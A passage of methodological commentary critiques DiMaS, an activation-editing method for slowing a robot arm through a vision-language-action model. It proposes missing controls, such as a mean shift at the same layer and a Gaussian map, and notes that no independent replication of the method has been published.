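DiMaS differs from its baselines in several ways at once, including where it edits. It acted on one late layer of the action expert, whereas the mean shift and one of the two regression shifts acted on every layer of the vision-language model. Changing the layer alone can reverse the effect of DiMaS, so the baselines might also have done better if applied elsewhere. The classifier gate is a smaller concern because the mean shift and the regression shifts used gates too, though fast and slow are harder to separate in the vision-language model.

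Only the other regression shift acted in the action expert. It changes an activation just enough to alter the predicted speed, and in the plots by Khayatan and colleagues, shifts of about this size barely move the fast activations. The obvious missing control is a mean shift at the same layer, because every transport plan has the same average displacement as the difference in means. Several other controls would help to isolate what matters, all with the same gate, layer and strength:

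| Control | What it would mean if it worked as well as DiMaS |
|---|---|
| Mean shift | Different displacements for different activations are unnecessary |
| Moving halfway to the target mean | Pairing individual activations is unnecessary |
| Moving halfway to the nearest target activation | Lookup is enough without transport |
| Gaussian map | Means and covariances are enough |
| Plan of rank 10 or 50 | Matching groups of movements is enough |
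| Exact plan | The low-rank solver is unnecessary |

Moving halfway to the nearest target activation is a particularly informative comparison because it uses the same kind of lookup as the transport plan and produces equally realistic destinations, but doesn't require the edited activations to cover the whole target set. If it slowed the arm just as well, the benefit would come from blending in a similar slow movement, and the transport plan would be unnecessary.

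Multiplying each predicted displacement by a number below 1 is a much simpler way to reduce speed. Buurmeijer and colleagues included a similar control that directly limited the commanded vertical motion, and it performed well on their height limits. Editing activations is more useful for features that are hard to compute from a single movement, such as how the robot grasps a mug, but Khayatan and colleagues did not test DiMaS on such features. Jeong and colleagues cite DiMaS without testing it, and no independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026.
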